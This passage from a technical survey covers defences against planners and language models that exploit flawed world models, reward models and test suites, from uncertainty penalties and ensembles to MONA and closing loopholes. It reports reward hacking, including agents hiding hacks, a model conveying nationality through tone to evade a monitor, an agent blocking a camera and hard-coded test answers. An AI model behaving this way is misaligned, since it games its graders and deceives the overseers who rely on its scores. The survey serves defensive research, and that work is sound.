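The three methods from 2018 and 2019 also repeat the cycle described earlier of adding the agent's real experience to the records and retraining the world model. This partly corrects exploitation, because the agent carries out the plans that the model overrates and records the disappointing results. Plans that the model underrates may go untested, like the cheat that the ExploitGym agents wrongly expected to fail. Kurutach and colleagues suggest deliberately sending the agent to places where the models disagree, but leave this to future work.

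Data aggregation (DAgger), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, applies the same principle to imitation. An expert supplies the correct actions for the situations the learner gets into, not only those an expert would reach.

Collecting fresh data assumes that somebody can afford the failures and will notice them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention near-accidents in self-driving cars as data that nobody can easily collect on demand. Their method, RENEW, instead asks which of two simulated sequences is more realistic and adjusts the world model to agree. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to sequence $\sigma$, the predicted chance that a judge finds $\sigma_0$ more realistic than $\sigma_1$ is

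$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Training raises this probability for the sequences that the judge prefers. RENEW starts most of its sequences in states where the members of an ensemble disagree, so few of its questions cover what the model has already learned.

In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, randomly chosen comparisons made the pretrained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

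The evidence is preliminary. A program with access to the true rules answered all the questions, so the study doesn't show how well people would answer them. It also measured prediction errors and uncertainty, not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. Comparisons carry little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match the accuracy reached with 1,000 recorded moves. Because RENEW targets uncertainty, it will rarely select questions about a mistake that the whole ensemble makes with confidence.

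### Restraining the planner itself

A developer can also leave the world model alone and limit what the planner does with it. One common way is to penalise policies for moving away from the recorded behaviour:

$$\max_\pi\ \hat{J}(\pi) - \beta\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{data}}),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two policies and $\beta$ how much it costs. This needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty, but it assumes that good behaviour looks much like the behaviour in the data.

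Yu and colleagues tested a case where this is false. They recorded a half-cheetah learning to run, then changed the rewards to favour jumping. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new rewards. Three methods that stayed close to the data and used no world model scored 1,070 or less. Planning with an unpenalised world model scored 2,971, and MOPO, which adds an uncertainty penalty, scored 4,017. The penalty allowed the unfamiliar plan in this case because the model could predict it well enough.

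Another way to restrain a planner is to let it search less. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts with five three-step candidate plans from a trained policy. It makes one small improvement to each, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then replans. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per action, while the standard planner used for comparison takes 9,216.

They also build the uncertainty penalty into the planner's objective:

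$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\left(\gamma^h \hat{r}_h - \lambda u_h\right) + \gamma^H \hat{q}_H - \lambda u_H.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps planned and $\hat{q}_H$ is the predicted value of everything after them. The uncertainty $u$ is the product of the average and the spread of several networks' value predictions. The penalty works only if values are positive, since a negative average would turn it into a bonus.

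Dream-MPC's smaller search beat the original planner by 20.5% on average over 24 tasks when used with BMPC, which already had a strong policy. It did worse than the original planner when used with TD-MPC2, whose policy is much weaker. On one group of tasks, the TD-MPC2 policy alone scored 367, Dream-MPC scored 433 and the original planner scored 657. Restricting the search therefore lowers performance a lot if the starting plans are poor.

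Planning further ahead or improving the plans for longer sometimes lowered the score. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the model may be inaccurate beyond the number of steps it was trained to predict. The uncertainty penalty had mixed effects. Removing it from Dream-MPC lowered the score slightly on three of four tasks and raised success at pressing a button from 67% to 100%, though with only three runs per task. Adding it to TD-MPC2's own planner made performance worse in all three groups of tasks.

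### Can planners do without pessimism?

Most of these defences make a planner avoid unfamiliar plans, even when they are better. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should sometimes try such plans to find out whether they work.

Their simplest example has two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data differ about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty never plays the second. Suppose another agent spends ten of its 100 turns on the second machine and then sticks with whichever is better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 times, compared with about 50 for the first agent. If it pays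 out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times, four fewer than the first agent.

The two approaches have different objectives. If $m$ stands for a world model that is consistent with the data, they are

$$\max_\pi\,\min_m\, J(\pi, m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_m\left[J(\pi, m)\right].$$

One approach optimizes for the worst plausible world, and the other, the Bayesian approach, optimizes average performance across plausible worlds. Ni and colleagues approximate the range of plausible worlds with an ensemble of 100 networks and use the same network throughout each simulation. Kurutach and colleagues had found that using one network per simulation allowed overfitting, but Ni and colleagues' policy has a memory, so it can work out from its experience which world it is in and adapt.

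Their system, NEUBAY, also uses long simulations, typically 64 to 512 steps. Any simulation that stops early needs an estimate of the rewards still to come, and without a penalty this estimate tends to be too high. Discounting multiplies the estimate after $H$ steps by $\gamma^H$, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it keeps 95% of its value after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and under 1% after 512. Long simulations therefore rely less on this estimate and more on predicted rewards, which helps if the model stays accurate.

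NEUBAY drops the penalty and the fixed limit on simulation length, but it still uses the ensemble's disagreement to keep simulations accurate, ending each one when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. A stricter cutoff at the 90th percentile shortened simulations and lowered the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the 80.1 average to 65.9.

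The best conservative method scored 83.6 on those tasks. NEUBAY set a new best average on seven of the study's 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It did comparatively well on poor data and on data that covered many situations. It was among the best methods on only three of the 15 datasets with mediocre data and narrow coverage.

Ni and colleagues also put the penalty back into their own system. They scaled it by the average uncertainty in each dataset, so the values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with MOPO's:

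| Penalty ($\lambda$) | Average over 12 walking and running datasets | Average over 4 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

The averages don't show how much results varied between datasets. On one hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. In the mazes, even a small penalty ruined performance, yet the best conservative method, which has a different design, scored more than twice as much as NEUBAY across all six maze datasets. The right amount of pessimism seems to depend on the data and the rest of the system.

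A developer may have no safe way to find that amount. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real environment, which they describe as common practice for these benchmarks. A developer with only recorded data could not make that check.

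## Do the same protections work for search guided by a reward model?

When a separate program ranks a language model's answers, developers control the scorer just as robotics engineers control their world model. They can lower its scores where it may be wrong, combine it with other scorers, or search less. Researchers have tried all three on best-of-N, which fails because a larger search is more likely to find answers that the scorer badly overrates.

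### Limiting how far selection can shift the answers

Huang and colleagues designed a replacement for best-of-N called InferenceTimePessimism. It favours answers with high scores but limits how much more likely any answer can become. The method aims for the distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\hat{r}(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the amount of caution. The threshold $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The procedure has four steps:

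1. Sample N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the weights (the part of the formula after $\pi_{\text{ref}}$) average 1 over these answers.
3. Go through a batch of sampled answers one at a time. Reject any that score below $\lambda$, and accept the others with probability $(\hat{r}(y)-\lambda)/(R_{\max}-\lambda)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
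4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random answer if the whole batch fails.

Suppose the base model's answers get only three different scores, and the highest possible score is 1:

| Score | Share of the base model's answers | Share returned with $\beta = 1$ | Share returned with $\beta = 0.1$ | Share returned by best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 38% | 0% | almost 0% |
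| 0.6 | 40% | 46% | 48% | almost 0% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 16% | 52% | almost 100% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a top-rated answer becomes 5.2 times as likely as in a single sample, and a larger N does not increase this. In the earlier example with one overrated, worthless answer in 10,000, best-of-N returned that answer 63% of the time at 10,000 samples. InferenceTimePessimism would return it in about one of 10,000 runs at any large N, because the answer's score is barely higher than the rest. If the scorer rated the answer 2 instead of 1, the method with $\beta = 0.1$ would still return it in only about one of 900 runs.

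The limit works because it also limits the damage from the scorer's errors. As before, $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error. Let $C_\pi$ be the average, over the answers a selection method returns, of how many times likelier the method has made each one. The scorer's average error on the returned answers is then at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. For best-of-N, $C_\pi$ can grow in proportion to N. InferenceTimePessimism maximises the average score minus a penalty of $\beta(C_\pi - 1)/2$, so it makes a larger shift only if the average score rises enough to outweigh the added penalty.

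Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss compared with an ideal policy is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

where $C$ is the ideal policy's own value of $C_\pi$. Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes every term equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. With $C = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is about 0.007 and the search needs roughly 7,000 samples.

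The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, but quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer rarely knows.

Huang and colleagues ran InferenceTimePessimism in the same Phi-3-Mini tests as best-of-N, with up to 8,192 samples. The table gives each method's change in accuracy from the base model, in percent, with best-of-N first. MMLU here means exam questions in mathematics and chemistry, and MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems.

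| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

The clearest benefit is on GSM8K with OASST, where InferenceTimePessimism turned a loss into a small gain. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that best-of-N does well here because every answer is either right or wrong. They expect InferenceTimePessimism to have a larger advantage when graders judge whole proofs, but did not test this.

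### Choosing how hard to search

A developer can also keep best-of-N and draw fewer samples. HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best number using a calibration set of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. It converts each reward-model score to a percentile $u$, so that true quality becomes a function $r^*(u)$. The average quality under best-of-N is $\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$, and HedgeTune looks for the N at which this stops rising:

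$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the earlier ranking, the bottom half and top 1% were bad, except for a few good answers at the very top. Without those few, best-of-N returns a good answer with probability $0.99^N - 0.5^N$, which peaks at 93% near N = 6.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of the N candidates at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. At the best setting, the covariance between score and true quality is zero among the answers the method returns, so higher scores no longer go with better answers. If the reward model ranks answers backwards, the best setting is to ignore its scores and give every candidate equal odds.

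The main obstacle is getting the true scores. Because calibration happens only once, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every candidate. In their own experiments, a gold reward model had scored 12,600 answers to each prompt, which is unusually many. A developer relying on human judges might have 1,000 labelled answers in total, and a random 1,000 would include only about ten from the top 1% of the ranking. Yet best-of-100 takes its answer from that top 1% about 63% of the time, so the developer would need to label high-scoring answers deliberately. The best N may also differ between prompts, which a single calibration can't detect.

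Ni and colleagues' planner had a similar weakness, since they tuned it by testing it in the real environment.

### A penalty for each unusual answer

InferenceTimePessimism and HedgeTune don't estimate how reliable the scorer is on a particular answer. MOPO makes such an estimate for each simulated step and subtracts it from the predicted reward. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do the same for language-model answers, using a method they call caution:

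1. The language model answers a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label the answers.
2. The reward model reads each answer, and the researchers record its internal activations at an early layer.
3. A small network learns to predict these activations from the same text.
4. For each new candidate, the program measures the network's prediction error and subtracts it from the reward model's score.

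Write $T(y)$ for the reward model's activations on answer $y$ and $P(y)$ for the network's prediction. The adjusted score is

$$\tilde{r}(y) = \hat{r}(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The network should predict well on answers like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones, where the reward model is also more likely to be wrong. The idea reverses an exploration technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states that it predicts badly.

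Yu, Wu and Block tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model from OASST, the project behind the weakest scorer in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions, then also tried it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates, and in brackets the best accuracy at any number of candidates from 1 to 512:

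| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from heavy search in every case. On GSM8K, caution with 512 candidates even beat the reward model's best result. The paper's appendix gives the penalty's weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. A weight of 0.2 reached only 72.5% in a separate GSM8K test, so the main result must have used a weight close to 0.8.

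### When the penalty works better alone

The reward model selected answers poorly on BigBench-Hard. Its best accuracy across all candidate counts was 17.3%. Those counts include one candidate, where there is nothing to select, so the language model's own accuracy can't be much higher than that. Choosing the candidate the reward model scored highest out of 512 cut accuracy to 1.7%. Selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, even though the penalty carries no direct information about correctness. Combining the penalty with the reward model's scores gave only half that accuracy.

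On these tasks, then, a very high score was a warning sign. Pessimism is designed for a scorer that is useful on typical answers and unreliable on strange ones. If the answers it scores highest are usually wrong, the developer should stop using the scorer, and a few true scores from BigBench-Hard would have been enough to reveal this problem.

Part of the penalty's effect comes from the format of the answers. The GSM8K prompt specified that the final number should follow a row of hash marks. For one question, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing this line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block note that most answers to easier problems contain the right number, and the penalty helps by filtering out those in the wrong format.

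Format may also explain the 1.7% score. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few options, so guessing should score higher than that. Long answers could have reached the 1,024-token limit before giving a result, or given it in a form the checker did not recognise. The study does not separate these failures from bad reasoning, so it is unclear how much better the reasoning is in the answers that caution selects.

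Predictor networks that copied the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but gave slightly lower accuracy with many candidates. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that these networks also predicted the activations on unusual answers too well to detect those answers reliably. Predicting the output of a random network, as some curiosity methods do, helped much less than predicting the reward model's own activations.

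They also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right about familiar features of an answer. MOReL relies on a similar assumption about its known region. An answer that looks ordinary but exploits a flaw in the reward model would receive almost no penalty.

### Asking several reward models

Ensembles can help with such an answer if their members have different flaws. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Here is how the three rules treat some invented scores from five reward models, with half the variance subtracted:

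| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits one model | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 20 | 7.2 | 4 | −13.3 |
| Exploits a shared flaw | 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging the reward models' scores ranks the answer that only one model overrates above the sound answer, while the two conservative rules do not. All three rules give the top rank to the answer that every model overrates.

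Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and took the true scores from a larger gold reward model. With up to 12,500 samples, quality did not drop under either conservative rule, but it did drop under averaging when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, the ensembles ended up about 75% better than a typical single reward model.

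Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time.

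Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to share errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single reward model. Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors, such as giving high scores to a long reply that did not answer the question. Language models trained against the ensembles still learned to write overly long summaries and overuse stock answer formats.

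The different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Coste's study, like Gao's, used a gold model both to label the data and to judge the results, so it could not detect the gold model's biases. Every member of an ensemble can learn the same bias from human preferences, and adding members won't reveal it. This bias is specification error, as defined earlier.

Taking the lowest score also requires scores to be comparable across reward models. A reward model trained on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt learns only the difference between their scores, so each model can add its own constant for each prompt. A model with a low constant would then always give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model so that its scores for the two answers in a pair add up to roughly zero.

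Later ensemble designs need less computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the members share most of their weights and differ only in their output layers or in small added modules. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found members with common pretraining less useful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches. It cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

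Training puts more pressure on an ensemble than a single round of selection does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgement of four models from different developers. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The experiment used averaging, so it doesn't show whether a more conservative rule for combining the judgements would have prevented the decline.

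### What a shared flaw does to a search

Suppose a language model can't solve a task, so every answer it tries is bad. Each scorer wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and the search succeeds if it finds one that every scorer passes. If the errors are independent, three scorers all pass the same bad answer only once in 8,000 times. Now suppose that 3% of bad answers hit a flaw that all the scorers share, and the rest of each scorer's errors are independent. Each scorer is as accurate as before, but the panel is much weaker:

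| Scorers | Bad answers that pass, independent errors | Bad answers that pass, shared flaw | Chance of finding one in 1,000 tries, independent errors | Chance of finding one in 1,000 tries, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.0% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 3.0% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 3.0% | 0.03% | almost 100% |

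After the second scorer, adding more hardly helps. In a search of 1,000 bad answers, about 30 will hit the shared flaw.

Recent measurements suggest that the shared-flaw columns are closer to reality. Developers now often use language models as judges, either to score answers or to choose the better of two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both measured how often such judges make the same mistakes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then $n$ judges provide about as much evidence as

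$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many judges a developer adds, this can't exceed $1/\rho$.

| Panel | Study | Error correlation | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 |
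| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |

The three scorers that share a flaw in the earlier example have an error correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for three frontier models from different companies. Those models were right about 92% of the time, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more varied but didn't always improve its verdicts. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of one set of comparisons, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, but it outperformed them on a set about safety.

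Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People also disagreed on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the human labellers did not choose.

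In both studies, the judges rated fixed sets of answers, with no search involved. Best-of-N would select the answers that the panel rates highest, including those that exploit a flaw the judges share. The average correlation can also hide a problem, because Hossain and colleagues found that it can fall even as majority votes become less reliable when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges. They recommend checking a panel against a small set of trusted labels before using it, which is the same kind of data that HedgeTune needs.

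### Long tasks and test suites

The protections also work for search guided by a reward model, at least when small models write short answers. Most of the gains occur when the reward model is weak, and there is much less to correct when it is good.

None of these studies tested an agent that works for hours with tools. A developer may be able to afford only a few attempts at such a task, which leaves less selection among attempts to restrain. Each attempt also contains thousands of actions, many of them unusual but harmless, and a detector like caution would have to pick out the few unusual ones that matter. Conservative training may not be a safe substitute, since *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that it can increase reward hacking when the model later continues to learn online.

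Test suites are a harder case because they return only a pass or a fail, so a wrong program that passes gets the same score as a correct one. In an earlier example, 20% of a model's programs were correct and another 5% were wrong but passed. With $\beta$ at 0.25 or below, InferenceTimePessimism would return only passing programs, so 80% of its answers would be correct, the same as if it picked a passing program at random. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the method more cautious, but it would then return failing programs too, and only 35% of its answers would be correct.

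The method does suppress passing programs when they are very rare. With $\beta = 0.1$ and one passing program in 10,000, it returns a passing program only about 0.1% of the time. That would block most hacks on an impossible task, but also most real solutions to a very difficult one.

Caution can't be applied directly either, because a test suite has no internal activations to predict. The closest equivalent to an ensemble is a second suite written by a different author, and it helps only if the two authors did not overlook the same cases.

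## Can they reach planning that takes place inside the model?

When a reasoning model plans against its grader, it scores its options with its own forecast, which developers cannot directly edit. MOPO subtracts its penalty from the number the planner uses to choose. A reasoning model may never write down such a number, and even if it does, it may base its choice on something else. Researchers can suppress a model's internal representation of its grader, but when Beigi and colleagues did so, the model lost partly working solutions as well as hacks.

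Developers therefore have to work indirectly, by changing the grader, the rewards in training, the instructions or the amount of search, and hoping this changes how the model plans. The table lists the closest counterpart to each defence. "Tested" means that researchers have measured the counterpart's effect on hacking by language models, usually small ones on short tasks.

| Defence for planners with simulators | Counterpart for a reasoning model | Status |
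|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | Doubt about what the designers want | Partly tested, in gridworlds |
| Short horizon | Training each step on its own reward | Tested, on two-step tasks |
| Fresh data | Closing loopholes as they appear | Tested |
| Pessimism over an ensemble | Cautious combined rewards in training | Partly tested, with reward models |
| Switching between simulators | Graders that vary from task to task | Only proposed |
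| Penalty on the predicted reward | Penalty when a monitor flags a hack | Tested |
| No close equivalent | Instructions and a way to decline | Tested |
| Less search | Quantilizers | Only proposed for internal planning |

### Doubt about what the designers want

An agent can be unsure what its grader will accept or what its designers want. Doubt about the grader lowers the grade the agent expects from a hack. This may deter the agent, but it may also lead it to hide the hack, as happened on ExploitGym. Doubt about what the designers want lowers the value of the hack itself, even if no one would notice it.

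*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents planners with this second kind of doubt. The agent treats the designer's reward function as evidence about the goal, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her practice map has no lava, so she forgets to include it in the reward function. A reward function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the robot can't tell whether she wants it to avoid lava or doesn't care.

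Suppose the reward for a route $\xi$ is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ counts features such as squares of grass and $w$ gives each feature a weight. The designer writes down weights $\tilde{w}$, while the weights she really wants are $w^*$. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that work well on the practice map $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

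The expectation covers the routes that a robot following $\tilde{w}$ would take on that map, and $\beta$ sets how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. The robot then samples several possible weights $w_i$ and picks the route that does best in the worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\,\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes nine. If lava has a weight of 0, the direct route scores −5 and the detour −9, so the direct route is better. If every weight from −10 to 10 fits the evidence, the direct route could score as low as −15, so the robot takes the detour.

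In the experiments, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped in a version designed to resemble reward hacking, where two sensors had always agreed in practice but disagreed about lava. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

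Choosing the worst case separately for each square worked better than choosing it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled set of weights is rarely accurate for every kind of terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both versions among several ways to avoid actions with uncertain rewards. However, a robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true goal is among the candidates, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only candidates that were weighted sums of features.

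The same reasoning would help in the route-finding example. Two goals fit the test suite: answering the five visible pairs, and finding the shortest route between any two towns. The lookup table satisfies only the first, while the real algorithm satisfies both, so a worst-case planner would write the algorithm even if it were certain that the suite checked only five pairs. Accounting for doubt about the goal can therefore address specification error, but penalizing uncertainty about the grader cannot.

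This works only if the agent is trying to achieve the designers' goal. An agent that is trying to maximize its score can still submit the lookup table, even if it is very unsure what the designers want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the right objective into their planner, but the developers of a reasoning model would have to instill it through training, using graders that are also imperfect.

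A simpler remedy is to state the goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts classic safety gridworlds into text for language models. In one, a boat earns reward for moving onto arrow tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps. The prompt normally gave no goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score, which measures the intended behaviour, rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning version scored 48 without that instruction.

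Çağatan and Zhao conclude that stating the task does not by itself remove the failure. However, the instruct model's visible reward was also very low before the change, at −20. The model was playing the game badly by either measure, so the comparison is better evidence about competence than about reward hacking.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A planner with a flawed simulator can look fewer steps ahead so that prediction errors have less time to build up. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the horizon for a different reason, to keep training from reinforcing actions that set up a later reward hack.

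Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \ge i}\gamma^{j-i}\,r_j\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max\ \left(r^I_i + r^A_i\right).$$

The approval score is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to pursue long-term plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer.

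In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another when its program passed. Suppose simple tests and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, but the program then earns 1 on the simple tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 2 and 1.6, and favours simple tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the first step, which are equal, so it doesn't push the model towards simple tests.

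The model given ordinary training wrote trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods had the same rewards available, and both models tried the hack during training.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's decisions.

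In the third experiment, a simple gridworld agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the released data that ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never led to it and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. The approval in that comparison was unusually good, because it came from a policy that already did the task properly.

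Heath then replaced it with approval from a trained classifier. The best version still produced no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough either to hack or to do what was intended.

Approval also has to be based on predictions, not results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the loan task, the model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the hack returned. An overseer who can approve only what looks sensible in advance will also reject good plans that nobody understands yet. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

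MONA's biggest limitation here is that it changes what training rewards without shortening the model's own planning. A chain of thought of any length can fit inside one step, so the model can think of a hack, predict that it will pass and submit it, all within that step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their programming agent could still hard-code the expected answers in its second step, which MONA would not discourage.

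Smaller steps would help prevent some hacks. If each command is a step, an agent that edits a test file must get approval for that edit before the improved test results count. But somebody has to judge thousands of commands, and the agent still has an incentive to make each one look good. MONA has not yet been tried on long tasks with a model that reasons at length before acting.

### Closing loopholes as they appear

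Engineers can improve a planner's simulator by adding records of plans that failed. The closest equivalent for a test suite is to find the hacks and close the loopholes they use. Unlike correcting a simulator, this repairs the grader rather than the agent's beliefs. The agent's old beliefs become false, and it can learn new ones.

Beigi and colleagues took their coding model at training step 180, when about 40% of its submissions were hacks, and continued training several copies with different graders. They did not tell the model about the change.

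In three copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. After another 60 steps, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of submissions, depending on which one they had left open, and that loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model got better at explaining the remaining loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more often.

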